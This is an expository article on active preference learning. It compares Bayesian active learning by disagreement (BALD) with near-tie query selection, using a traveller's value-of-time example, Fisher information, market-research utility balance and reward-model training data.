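# Bayesian active learning by disagreement and near-tie questions for learning preferences

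## The task: learning what someone prefers from few questions

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that uses a person's choices to estimate how much they value different options. It is used to recommend films, estimate what travellers would pay for a faster road, and train chatbots to give answers that people like. The data are slow to collect because they come from people, one judgement at a time. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. When learning preferences, it chooses its queries, each of which is one question to a person, usually "which of these two do you prefer?"

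One way to choose the next question is to ask a near-tie query, a comparison between two options that the current model rates almost equally. Another, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), is to ask a question on which the models still compatible with the earlier answers make confident but conflicting predictions. The two methods often choose the same question, but they choose different ones when a person's answers are noisy.

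### Why comparisons, and what they cost

People can often say which of two answers to a legal question is better even if they couldn't write a good one themselves, or which of two hotels is better even if they couldn't say whether one deserves 71 or 78 out of 100. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give this as a reason why developers of language models collect comparisons. In their example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several chatbots, a person asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred the second reply, and that preference is the whole data point. Developers use many such preferences to fit a reward model, a learned scoring function that then guides the chatbot's training.

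Numerical scores are an alternative, but people use number scales differently, and one person's use of a scale can drift over time. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, with 100 people in each. The researchers randomly assigned each person either to give numbers, such as the distance between two cities or the age of a face in a photograph, or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the mistakes. For city distances, 46% of the comparisons derived from numbers were wrong, against 17% of the direct comparisons, and the median time was 305 seconds for giving numbers and 84 seconds for comparing directly. Direct comparison was faster and had lower error in all seven tasks.

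In principle this should not happen, since anyone who has two scores can sort them. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare items by scoring each one and picking the higher score. But their widest gaps come from tasks with a correct answer. When people judged advertising taglines, which is closer to a preference, the error rates were 29% and 31%, and "error" could only mean that people disagreed with one another.

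Later work also weakens the claim that comparisons are faster than ratings. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants were not significantly faster at comparing captions than at rating them, partly because a comparison roughly doubles the reading, though they found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) notes that simple ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons. A better argument for comparisons than speed is that they avoid having to calibrate a scale.

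Each question takes a lot of time for the information it yields. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss, however long the person thought about it. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) timed annotators who chose between two long chatbot answers based on a source document. A plain choice took 419 seconds on average. At that pace, comparing every pair among 100 such answers would take 4,950 comparisons and about 576 hours. The annotators also agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Collecting more comparisons reduces error slowly. Shah and colleagues show that when comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, the squared error of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons,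 so halving it takes about twice as many.

### From utilities to answers

A utility function is the usual model of a person's preferences. It gives each option a number, called its utility, which is higher for options the person likes more. The utility of option A is written u(A). Comparisons reveal only differences between utilities, because adding 10 to every option's utility would not change any choice.

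People do not always pick the option with the higher utility. They misread, they tire, and on a close call they may answer one way today and the other way tomorrow. An answer model therefore turns the utility difference into a probability. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the logistic curve:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

When two options have equal utilities, the probability of choosing either is 50%. A utility difference of 1 raises the probability of choosing the better option to 73%, a difference of 2 to 88% and a difference of 3 to 95%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the Bradley-Terry model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

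The other standard choice, the probit model, goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927 and starts from a picture of how people choose. Each time someone considers an option, its felt value is its utility plus a random error drawn from a bell curve, and the person picks whichever option feels better at that moment. If each error has standard deviation σ, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ))

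where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve lying below z. In practice the choice between the two models matters little. If the probit curve is stretched by a factor of 1.7, it gives 72%, 88% and 96% where Bradley–Terry gives 73%, 88% and 95%, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar. Bradley–Terry is simpler to compute, which is one reason that *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) gives for building on it.

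Both models make the strong assumption that one number per option is enough to describe a person's preferences. Under Bradley–Terry, if the odds are 2 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, they must be 6 to 1 for A over C. No utility function fits a person who tends to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Under these formulas, predicting the answer to a comparison is also a yes-or-no classification problem. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, define g(A, B) = u(A) − u(B) and treat the pair as a single input. With suitable units, the probability of the answer "A" is Φ(g), which is the formula for a probit classifier. The classifier's decision boundary, where its predicted answer flips, is the set of pairs with g = 0, meaning the person is indifferent between A and B. Methods for choosing which photographs or medical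 records to label can therefore also be used to choose which comparisons to ask.

### A traveller with an unknown price

The running example is a traveller who will pay up to w dollars to save an hour. At the start, w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 64. Each query offers a slow train or one that arrives an hour sooner and costs p dollars more, so choosing a query means choosing p. Measured in dollars, the fast train's utility exceeds the slow train's by w − p. The traveller leans towards the fast train when p is below w and towards the slow one when p is above it, so the decision boundary is at p = w. If the time saved could also vary, the boundary would be the line p = w × t for a saving of t hours, and $15 for half an hour would test the same value of w as $30 for an hour.

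Transport economists ask real travellers this question. Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley (2016) analysed 12,705 such choices in *Understanding valuation of travel time changes*, made by British car travellers who each faced eight scenarios. They call the extra cost divided by the time saved the boundary value of travel time, and each answer indicates whether the traveller's own value of time is above or below it. The range in the example is realistic. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists federal values of $21.80 an hour for local personal travel and $28.20 an hour for travel between cities, in 2024 dollars.

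Hess, Daly and Börjesson (2020), in *A critical appraisal of the use of simple time-money trade-offs*, found that questions mentioning only time and money can give different values from questions that also mention, for instance, reliability. They also found it unclear what respondents take "travel time" to include. The example ignores these problems and assumes that a single w exists.

### What an answer settles and what it leaves open

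The posterior is the probability distribution over possible models given the answers so far. In the example, each model is a value of w. Suppose for now that the traveller makes no mistakes, and chooses the fast train when it costs $32 more. The posterior is then zero below $32 and uniform from $32 to $64.

Entropy measures how much uncertainty a distribution contains, in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability q of "yes", it is

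h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The answer to a yes-or-no question has one bit of entropy if "yes" and "no" are equally likely, 0.47 bits if "yes" has a 90% chance, and none if the answer is certain. When several possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is the base-2 logarithm of their number. If w matters only to within a dollar, the traveller's w is at first equally likely to be in any of 64 one-dollar bands, so its entropy is 6 bits. The answer at $32 leaves 32 bands, or 5 bits.

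Now suppose the traveller makes mistakes, so that one answer in ten contradicts w whatever the price. This is cruder than the Bradley–Terry model, in which mistakes cluster near the boundary. The same choice of the fast train at $32 now leaves 90% of the probability on the upper half of the range and 10% on the lower half. The entropy is 5.47 bits, so the answer has removed about half a bit, compared with a whole bit for a reliable answer.

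That randomness is response noise, the part of a person's answers that stays unpredictable even when the model is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not yet knowing the right model, and more answers can reduce it. Both can produce the same forecast. Suppose a traveller never answers by mistake and their w could be anything from $0 to $64. At a price of $32, the forecast is 50/50 because half of the possible values imply "fast" and half imply "slow". This uncertainty is all epistemic, and the answer will rule out half of the values. Now suppose a traveller's w is known to be exactly $32 and they answer as Bradley–Terry describes. The forecast at $32 is again 50/50, but this time because the traveller is indifferent. The uncertainty is all response noise, so the answer will be random and teach us nothing about w.

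When a project pools answers from many people, some of the apparent noise comes from differences in what they want. Liu and colleagues point out that the basic Bradley–Terry model assumes all annotators share one utility function. If two annotators each answer with perfect consistency but want different things, the model treats their disagreements as random error. A common fix gives each annotator a number β that multiplies the utility difference, with a higher β for people whose choices follow the shared utilities more closely. This accounts for careless annotators but not for ones with different tastes.

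### The query loop

Most active preference learners run the same cycle:

1. Fit the model: compute the posterior from the answers collected so far, or use the starting assumptions if there are none.
2. Score the candidate queries with an acquisition function, a formula that ranks them by how useful their answers should be.
3. Ask the person the query with the highest score.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.
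5. Stop if the budget has run out, if the posterior is narrow enough for the purpose, or if no remaining query is worth its cost. Otherwise go back to step 2.

For the traveller, the candidates are prices. The learner might stop after ten questions, or once it has pinned w down to within $2.

The acquisition function makes the learner active by choosing each query. Uncertainty sampling picks the query whose predicted answer is closest to even odds, while BALD picks the one whose answer should give the most information about the model's parameters. Replacing step 2 with a random draw gives the random baseline, which is the same learner trained on the same number of randomly chosen queries. An acquisition function has to beat that baseline to justify its extra computation.

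The loop plans only one question ahead. Finding the best set of questions is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a fast method that always works. However, Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that the one-step approach can come close to the optimum. They also found that their learner sometimes chose poor questions at the start, when it had little data to fit, and suggest picking the first few at random.

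### Origins

The idea of scoring a question by its expected information predates its use in machine learning. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure what an experiment adds to prior knowledge, and applied the measure to designing experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to make a decision. MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, used similar measures to choose which data a learner should collect next. He also pointed out that they assume the right answer is among the hypotheses under consideration, which may be their main weakness. If the traveller values an hour at $20 in the morning and $45 in the evening, no single w is right, but the posterior can still narrow around one. Houlsby and colleagues applied the approach to yes-or-no classification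 and pairwise preferences with flexible models, rearranged the calculation to work with the possible answers instead of the parameters, and named the method BALD.

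## Why near-tie questions teach more, and when they do not

### Halving the range

If the traveller never answers by mistake, and their price w for an hour saved could be anything from $0 to $64, the learner first asks about a train that is an hour faster and costs $32 more. The next question is about $48 if the traveller takes that train and $16 if not. Each answer halves the range, so after six questions it is $64/2⁶ = $1 wide. This procedure is usually called bisection. Every question is a near-tie query because it asks about the middle of the remaining range, which is also the learner's best estimate of w.

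Random prices require far more questions than bisection. If the learner draws each price uniformly at random from $0 to $64, n questions divide the range into n + 1 gaps, and the answers show which gap contains w. The average gap is 64/(n + 1) dollars wide, but w is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, so the gap containing w has an expected width of 128/(n + 2). This expected width reaches $1 after 126 questions. Reducing it to 50 cents takes another 128, whereas bisection needs only one more.

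The learner could have predicted most of those 126 answers, since someone who has paid $40 will also pay $10. On average, only about 9 of the 126 prices fall inside the range that is still open when the learner asks about them. A learner that drew prices at random from only the open range would cut it, on average, to two-thirds of its width with each question and would get to $1 in about 11 questions. Skipping questions with known answers therefore accounts for most of the reduction, from 126 questions to about 11, and asking about the middle of the range reduces 11 to 6. Hanneke (2011), in *Activized Learning*, credits Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) with the general form of the skipping rule, which is to ask about an example only if two models that fit all the earlier answers disagree about it. He regards this rule as a minimum standard for active learning.

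*Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (Dasgupta, 2005) explains that learning a single threshold on a line to an error rate of ε takes on the order of 1/ε random labels but only log(1/ε) well-chosen ones. Much of the theory of active learning is about how far this exponential reduction extends to other problems.

### Cutting the version space

Most preferences involve more than one unknown number. Suppose the traveller would also pay up to c dollars to avoid a change of trains, with c again anywhere from $0 to $64. Each candidate model is now a point in a square, with w along one side and c along the other. If a train saves an hour and a change for $64 extra, the line w + c = 64 cuts the square in half from corner to corner, and the traveller's answer eliminates one half. The version space is the set of models consistent with the answers so far. With ten unknowns, it is a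 region in ten dimensions, and each comparison makes a flat cut through it.

Tong and Koller (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning with Applications to Text Classification*, based their choice of query on this picture, and Tong and Chang (2001), in *Support Vector Machine Active Learning for Image Retrieval*, restate the argument. A learner that halves the version space with every question has, after any given number of questions, the smallest expected version space in the worst case. Computing the volume on each side of every possible cut is impractical, so Tong and Koller use a shortcut based on the support vector machine, a classifier that keeps its decision boundary as far as possible from the labelled examples on either side. The fitted classifier, seen as a point in the version space, is the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside, which is often near the middle of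 the space. A cut close to this centre should therefore divide the space roughly evenly. The distance from the centre to an example's cut equals the example's distance from the current decision boundary, so the learner can ask about the unlabelled example nearest the boundary.

For comparisons, the example nearest the boundary is the pair with the smallest estimated utility difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is also the pair whose predicted answer is closest to even odds, so choosing it is the same as uncertainty sampling. The geometric argument for this choice requires noiseless answers, feature vectors of equal length, and a sphere whose centre is near the middle of the version space. In a long, thin version space, the centre can be far from the middle, so the chosen question is not guaranteed to halve the space.

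Volume is also not always the right quantity to reduce. Six bisecting questions about time alone would reduce the square to a strip $1 wide and $64 high. Its area would be 1/64 of the original, as after any six perfect halvings, but the range of possible values for c would not have narrowed. Dasgupta, who assumes no prior probabilities over the models, measures progress by the diameter of the version space, the largest disagreement between any two models still in it.

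### What a noisy answer is worth

Real travellers make mistakes, and under the Bradley–Terry model they make most of them near the boundary, where this method concentrates its questions. Near-tie questions are still informative, and we can measure how informative using Fisher information, a standard statistical measure of how precisely an answer can determine a model's parameters.

Let z list the differences between the two options' features, for instance one hour and no changes, and let θ list the weights the person puts on those features. The utility difference is θ·z. Write q for the Bradley–Terry probability that the person chooses option A, and y for the answer, which is 1 for A and 0 for B. As θ changes, the log-probability of the observed answer changes with slope (y − q)z. This slope averages zero, and its variance is the Fisher information:

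I = q(1 − q) z zᵀ

The outer product z zᵀ is a square table whose entry in row i, column j is the difference in feature i times the difference in feature j. The information from separate answers adds up, and the inverse of the total approximates the variance of the estimated weights.

The factor q(1 − q) peaks at 0.25 when the options tie. It falls to 0.197 at a utility difference of 1, 0.105 at 2 and 0.045 at 3, so at a difference of 3 it takes five or six answers to match one at a tie. Near a tie, a small change in the weights noticeably shifts the odds of each answer. Far from a tie, the person would very likely choose the same option before and after the change. Answers are also most random near a tie, but the information depends on the square of the sensitivity divided by the randomness, so the higher sensitivity outweighs the added randomness.

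The other factor, z zᵀ, depends on how much the options differ. Paying $15 to save half an hour and paying $30 to save a full hour test the same value of w, but if w is $30 and the answers are noisy, the full-hour question gives four times as much information. Raising w by $4 makes the faster train worth $4 more in that question but only $2 more in the half-hour one, and information grows with the square of that change. A full-hour question is more informative than a perfectly balanced half-hour one even when one answer has a forecast probability of 88%. Two trains that are almost identical are always a near-tie, but the traveller's choice between them reveals almost nothing about w.

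Noise also reduces the advantage of near-tie questions. Suppose one unit of utility is worth $10, so that the traveller picks a train that is $10 better 73% of the time. If every question is exactly at the boundary, the standard error of the estimate of w is about 20/√n dollars after n answers, so reaching $1 takes 400 answers. If w is $32, random prices between $0 and $64 need about 690 answers for the same precision. Near-tie questions therefore need 42% fewer answers, a useful reduction but much smaller than the twentyfold one without noise. If the traveller is more consistent and one unit of utility is worth $1, random prices need 16 times as many answers as prices at the boundary. The gain depends on how wide the range of possible prices is compared with the range in which the traveller's choices are inconsistent.

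The exponential gain can survive a different kind of noise. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, assume that the chance of a mistake depends on which option the person really prefers, but not on how close the call is. The traveller who errs one time in ten at every price fits this assumption. Pallone and colleagues prove that always asking the question with the largest expected drop in entropy is then also the best policy over a whole series of questions. With two options and equal error rates, that question splits the posterior probability in half. At the traveller's error rate, each answer provides about 0.53 bits, so collecting 6 bits takes 11 or 12 questions, about twice as many as without noise but far fewer than 400. How much near-tie questions help therefore depends on how people's error rates change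 as the options get closer, and their errors on hard comparisons may fit neither model.

### Utility balance in market research

Market researchers arrived at the same idea, which they call utility balance, while designing surveys. A firm that wants to know what buyers would pay for a product's features shows respondents several versions and asks which they would choose. Designers used to build these choice sets as if every feature had a weight of zero. Huber and Zwerina (1996), in *The Importance of Utility Balance in Efficient Choice Designs*, instead used rough prior estimates of the weights to group options of similar utility. Across five designs, this reduced the number of respondents needed for a given accuracy by 10–50% compared with designs that specialists had already laid out carefully. The designs were fixed in advance, so none of the gain came from adapting questions to each person's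 answers.

Huber and Zwerina trade off utility balance against orthogonality (features vary independently of one another), level balance (each value of a feature appears equally often) and minimal overlap (the options in one question share few values). These three criteria make the options differ in informative directions, as measured by z zᵀ.

Balanced questions have an advantage only when people answer by choosing between options. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, studied a widely used survey program that asks respondents how much more they like one option than another. When the answer is a number, its information does not depend on the choice probability, so someone who says that the fast train is worth $25 more to them reveals as much as someone who says $0. Balancing the utilities then only restricts which questions the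 program can ask, and in simulations it reduced efficiency by 26.5% compared with a fixed orthogonal design. For two-way choices, Hauser and Toubia prove that the best questions become more balanced as people answer more accurately. This is consistent with the Fisher information, because when answers are accurate, even a modest gap in utility makes the choice predictable.

They also found a bias similar to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated the prize's value. A program that picks the question with the smallest estimated utility difference tends to pick one whose estimate is too small by chance, so the question is less balanced than it looks. This bias inflated the weights estimated from numerical answers, especially those of less important features. They found no significant bias of this kind in an adaptive method for choice questions.

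### Combining closeness with uncertainty

Uncertainty sampling ignores how well the learner knows each utility difference. Suppose the learner is sure that w is within $1 of $32, but c could be anything from $0 to $64, and one unit of utility is again worth $10. The learner then predicts a 50% chance that the person would pay $32 to save an hour, and the same chance that they would pay $32 to avoid a change. Across the plausible values of w, the true probability of paying for the hour ranges only from 47.5% to 52.5%, while across those of c, the probability of paying to avoid the change ranges from 4% to 96%. Uncertainty sampling therefore rates the two questions equally, even though only the one about the change is worth asking.

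Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, put a confidence interval around each pair's utility difference. The interval narrows as Fisher information accumulates in the direction of that pair. Their goal is to predict the preferred option in every pair, which requires only the sign of each difference. The sign is settled once the interval excludes zero, however wide it is, but even a narrow interval leaves the sign uncertain if it includes zero.

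Their greedy rule scores each pair as

score = half-width − |estimated utility difference|

and asks about the pair with the highest score. A positive score is the amount by which the interval must still shrink on its nearer side before it clears zero. A negative score means that the learner has already settled the pair. Three invented comparisons show how the rule differs from the alternatives:

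| Comparison | Interval | Estimated difference | Half-width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hotels | 1 to 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Two films | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Two restaurants | −1 to 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

Uncertainty sampling would select the question about the films, which have the smallest estimated difference. A rule based only on width would select the one about the hotels, although it is already clear which hotel the person prefers. The greedy rule selects the one about the restaurants.

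Zhao and Jun use a deliberately simple case to show that ignoring location can greatly increase the number of answers needed. There are d features, and each query tests one of them. All the true weights are 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. The number of answers needed to settle a weight's sign is proportional to one over the weight's square, so the last feature needs about 1/ε² and each of the others needs only a few. A rule that always reduces the widest interval divides its queries almost evenly, so every feature gets as many answers as the last one needs, and the total is of order d/ε². The greedy rule drops each feature once it has settled the sign, so its total is of order d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, these totals are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

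The greedy rule has a proof only for this case. Zhao and Jun's more general guarantee covers a more complex algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, it divides its questions among the pairs, aiming for narrow confidence intervals on those with utility differences near zero, and then drops the pairs it has settled. Apart from logarithmic factors, the leading term in the number of answers it needs is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method that is reliable on every problem of this type. The constant grows with the largest utility difference. The algorithm must ask all its chosen questions a second time before it fits the final model, because the confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of questions did not depend on the answers used to compute them.

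Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset, which records people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies. They used Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, to turn the text into features, and trained only a linear scoring function on those features. Each method chose 50 comparisons at a time, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four other methods. Plain uncertainty sampling did worse than the greedy rule at first but ended about level with it. D-optimal design, which shrinks the overall volume of uncertainty about the weights and ignores where each interval lies, did well early and then stalled. Both patterns would be expected if interval width matters most while the learner knows little, and distance from zero matters more once the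 intervals are narrow.

The advantage was less certain when the researchers used the learned scores to pick the best of eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks. On average, the greedy rule's picks scored higher than those of every alternative at all three labelling budgets, but the lead over D-optimal design was small and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

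Uncertainty sampling did worst of all on synthetic data. Zhao and Jun created 100 comparisons with 15 features, 60 of them easy, with large utility differences, and 40 hard. The options in each hard pair were very similar, with a feature difference only 0.15 times as long as in the easy pairs, so an answer about a hard pair carried less than 3% as much information as an answer about an easy one. Uncertainty sampling used its questions on the hard pairs, which all tested much the same direction, and left the intervals for many easy pairs wide. The algorithm that works in rounds did best. The size of its lead means less than the failure of uncertainty sampling, because the researchers measured success by the share of pairs whose interval excluded zero, which that algorithm is designed to raise.

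### Preferences that no question can halve

Even with perfectly reliable answers, some preferences can't be learned by bisection. Suppose a customer will accept a parcel only during one quarter-hour of the day, and each query asks whether they prefer delivery at a given time to collecting the parcel themselves. The day has 96 quarter-hours and a "no" eliminates only one, so a learner needs about 48 questions on average, whatever order it asks them in.

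Dasgupta proves a general version of this. He places the examples on a circle, where each possible boundary cuts off a different small arc containing a share ε of them. Each query tests at most one arc, so any active learner needs on the order of 1/ε labels, which is no better than choosing queries at random. The number of labels needed depends on the particular person, however. If the customer accepts deliveries during a six-hour stretch of the day, about four random questions will find an acceptable time, and bisection will find the two ends of the stretch with about a dozen more.

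A different kind of question can also restore the gain. In one of Dasgupta's examples, adding a few points from a second circle, which every candidate boundary divides in half, brings the number of labels back down to the order of log(1/ε). For the parcel, the equivalent would be asking the customer which of two delivery times is better. If the customer likes a time less the further it is from the ideal one, each answer rules out about half the day.

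Learning from ordinary comparisons is easier than many classification problems. When utility is a weighted sum of features, two identical options have a utility difference of zero, so the decision boundary always passes through the origin. Dasgupta reports that for such boundaries, with examples spread evenly in all directions and no noise, the number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. His hard cases matter more when utility has a narrow peak, as with the parcel.

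Hanneke describes his 2010 work with Balcan and Vaughan, which showed that the earlier negative results depend on requiring the learner to verify its own accuracy. If a customer never wants a delivery, a learner that guesses "never" after a few refusals is right, but it would have to ask about all 96 times to be certain. If the learner only has to find a good model, without proving that the model is good, then for any method that uses random examples there is an active method that eventually needs fewer labels. The result assumes noise-free answers, and "eventually" may mean only at very high accuracy. It is also hard to decide when to stop asking if the learner can't verify that its model is good.

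### When the learner looks in the wrong place

Near-tie questions are chosen using the current model, which may be wrong. Suppose w is $40 but the traveller refuses the $32 train by mistake. Plain bisection then searches only below $32. The traveller truthfully accepts $16, $24, $28, $30 and $31, so the search ends with w placed between $31 and $32. If one answer in ten is wrong, all six answers are correct only 53% of the time, so plain bisection ends in the wrong place almost half the time. A learner that keeps a posterior still assigns some probability to values of w above $32 after the refusal. That probability grows with each later acceptance until prices above $32 are worth asking about again.

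When there are many features, a few early answers can make even a model with a posterior confidently wrong about a whole class of options. Suppose a traveller turned down two expensive first-class tickets, and the model now predicts that they will never pay for first class. No comparison involving first class looks like a near-tie, so uncertainty sampling does not select one, and the error stays. Random questions would eventually expose it.

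For this reason many systems begin with random queries, as Houlsby and colleagues suggested for BALD. Tong and Chang's image search shows the user twenty random images in the first round and starts choosing images nearest the boundary only in the second, because that rule can be unstable with almost no data. Uncertainty sampling's slow start on Anthropic's data also suggests that early boundaries are a poor basis for choosing questions. But rough estimates can be good enough. When Huber and Zwerina used badly wrong prior estimates in their survey designs, the savings shrank but were still substantial.

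### True ties

Sometimes a person values both options equally, so each answer is a coin flip and the utility difference has no sign to find. Answers to near-ties are almost as random. Under Bradley–Terry, establishing the sign of a utility difference of 1 at the 95% confidence level takes about 20 independent answers to the same question. For a difference of 0.1, where the person picks the better option 52.5% of the time, it takes about 1,500.

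Zhao and Jun's analysis assumes no exact ties. A tied pair's interval would keep crossing zero, so its score would stay positive. Once every other pair was settled, the greedy rule would use the rest of the budget on the tied pair. None of those answers would help the person, who does not care which option wins. A sensible precaution is to treat a pair as settled once its whole interval lies within some small distance of zero. The case for near-tie questions is weaker still when the aim is to train a good model rather than to rank every pair, and some methods for training language models deliberately favour pairs with a large gap.

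A tie is still worth asking about while the learner does not know where it lies, as with the traveller's first question at $32. Uncertainty sampling gives that question the same score as one at a tie the learner has already located, because both forecasts are 50/50. Fisher information at a given w does not distinguish the two cases either, because it measures how strongly the answer depends on w, regardless of what the learner already knows. BALD does distinguish them, because it subtracts the randomness that would remain even if w were known.

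## Scoring a question by how much the plausible models disagree

BALD scores a question by how much its answer should reduce the learner's uncertainty about the person, measured in bits. A question with an even forecast therefore scores highly if the forecast comes from epistemic uncertainty, and zero if it comes entirely from response noise.

### From posterior entropy to conflicting predictions

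Let θ stand for the model's parameters, such as the traveller's price w. Let D be the answers so far, x the question and y the answer. H[θ | D] is the entropy of the current posterior. The learner can't know the answer before it asks, so it averages over the possible answers, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

BALD(x) = H[θ | D] − average over y of H[θ | y, x, D]

For the traveller who gives a wrong answer one time in ten, either answer to the first question at $32 cuts the entropy from 6 bits to 5.47, so the question scores 0.53 bits.

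We can get the same number without updating the posterior. The forecast for the answer is 50/50, so its entropy is 1 bit. If w were known, the answer would still have an entropy of 0.47 bits, because the traveller makes a mistake 10% of the time. The difference is again 0.53 bits.

The two calculations agree because both give the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric: the answer reveals as much about w as w would reveal about the answer. The proof starts from Bayes' rule, rearranged as

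p(θ | y, x, D) / p(θ | D) = p(y | x, θ) / p(y | x, D)

The left side is the factor by which an answer raises or lowers the probability of one particular model. The right side compares the probability that this model gave to the answer with the probability that all the models gave it on average. Now take logarithms and average over every combination of model and answer, as *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) does line by line. The left side becomes the expected fall in posterior entropy, and the right side becomes

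BALD(x) = H[y | x, D] − average over θ of H[y | x, θ]

The BALD score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of each model's prediction. It is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident. That can happen only if the models predict different answers, which explains the "disagreement" in BALD's name.

The score is never negative, because the entropy of an averaged prediction is at least as high as the average entropy of the individual predictions. But a particular answer can leave the learner more uncertain. Suppose the traveller takes the fast train at $32 and the learner repeats the question, now predicting the fast train with 82% probability. If the traveller takes it again, the entropy of the learner's beliefs falls from 5.47 to about 5.10 bits. If they take the slow train, the two answers cancel out and the entropy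 goes back up to 6 bits. On average, the entropy falls by 0.21 bits.

Houlsby and colleagues preferred the rearranged formula because it takes much less computation. With 1,000 candidate comparisons and two possible answers to each, the original formula needs 2,000 trial updates of the posterior. The rearranged formula needs only the current posterior and the entropies of yes-or-no answers, which are easy to calculate. The entropy of a posterior over many parameters is harder to calculate, because dividing each of ten weights into 64 bands would create more than 10¹⁸ cells, and estimates of entropy from random samples tend to be biased. Some flexible models have infinitely many parameters, and the original formula is not well defined for them.

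### Two models and three questions

Suppose only two models remain and they are equally likely. The table shows the probability each model gives to the answer "A" for three questions, with entropies in bits.

| Question | Model 1 | Model 2 | Averaged prediction | Its entropy | Models' average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two songs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two jackets | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
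| Two novels | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the songs and the jackets equally, because the forecast for each is 50-50, and it ranks the novels last. But the answer about the songs wouldn't help the learner tell which model is right, because both models give it the same probability. If the person picks jacket A, the probability of Model 1 rises from 50% to 90%. For the novels, an answer of "A" raises the probability of Model 1 to 64%, and "B" raises the probability of Model 2 to 83%.

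*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) writes BALD in an equivalent form, as the average distance between each model's prediction and the averaged prediction. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the jackets, each model's prediction is 0.531 bits from the average. For the novels, the distances are 0.168 and 0.126 bits, which average 0.147.

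BALD also avoids questions with predictable answers. Smith and Gal (2018) point out in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* that the score can't exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction. If that prediction gives one of two answers a 98% probability, the question scores at most 0.14 bits. BALD therefore shares a weakness with choosing near-tie questions. If every plausible model wrongly predicts that a traveller will refuse first class, no question about first class can score highly.

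### Variance as a shortcut

A simpler measure of disagreement is the variance of the predicted probability across models. It is 0 for the songs, 0.16 for the jackets and 0.04 for the novels, the same ranking as BALD.

To see why, let q be one model's predicted probability and m the average over all the models. When q is close to m, a parabola approximates the entropy curve:

h(q) ≈ h(m) + h′(m)(q − m) + ½h″(m)(q − m)²

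When we average over the models, the term with (q − m) vanishes, because deviations from an average cancel out. The average of (q − m)² is the variance, V. The curvature h″(m) is −1/(m(1 − m) ln 2), so subtracting the average of h(q) from h(m) gives

BALD ≈ V / (2 ln 2 × m(1 − m))

This gives 0.46 bits for the jackets and 0.137 for the novels, a little below the exact scores of 0.531 and 0.147.

Variance alone leaves out the division by m(1 − m), which matters when a forecast is lopsided. Suppose two models give probabilities of 0.99 and 0.85 for one question, and 0.58 and 0.42 for another. The first question has the lower variance, at 0.0049 against 0.0064, but its BALD score is three times as high, at 0.057 bits against 0.019. Its unlikely answer has a 1% chance under the first model and a 15% chance under the second, so that answer would be strong evidence for the second model.

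Smith and Gal also derive variance as an approximation to BALD, but their cruder expansion leaves out m(1 − m). For a yes-or-no question, their result equals the formula above when m is 0.5, so variance is a good substitute when forecasts are near 0.5.

Variance is popular in work on language models because it is easy to compute from several copies of a reward model. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues call the rule "infomax" in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) applies it to the 120 possible pairs of sixteen chatbot replies to each prompt, and picks the pair whose predicted choice varies most across 100 versions of the reward model.

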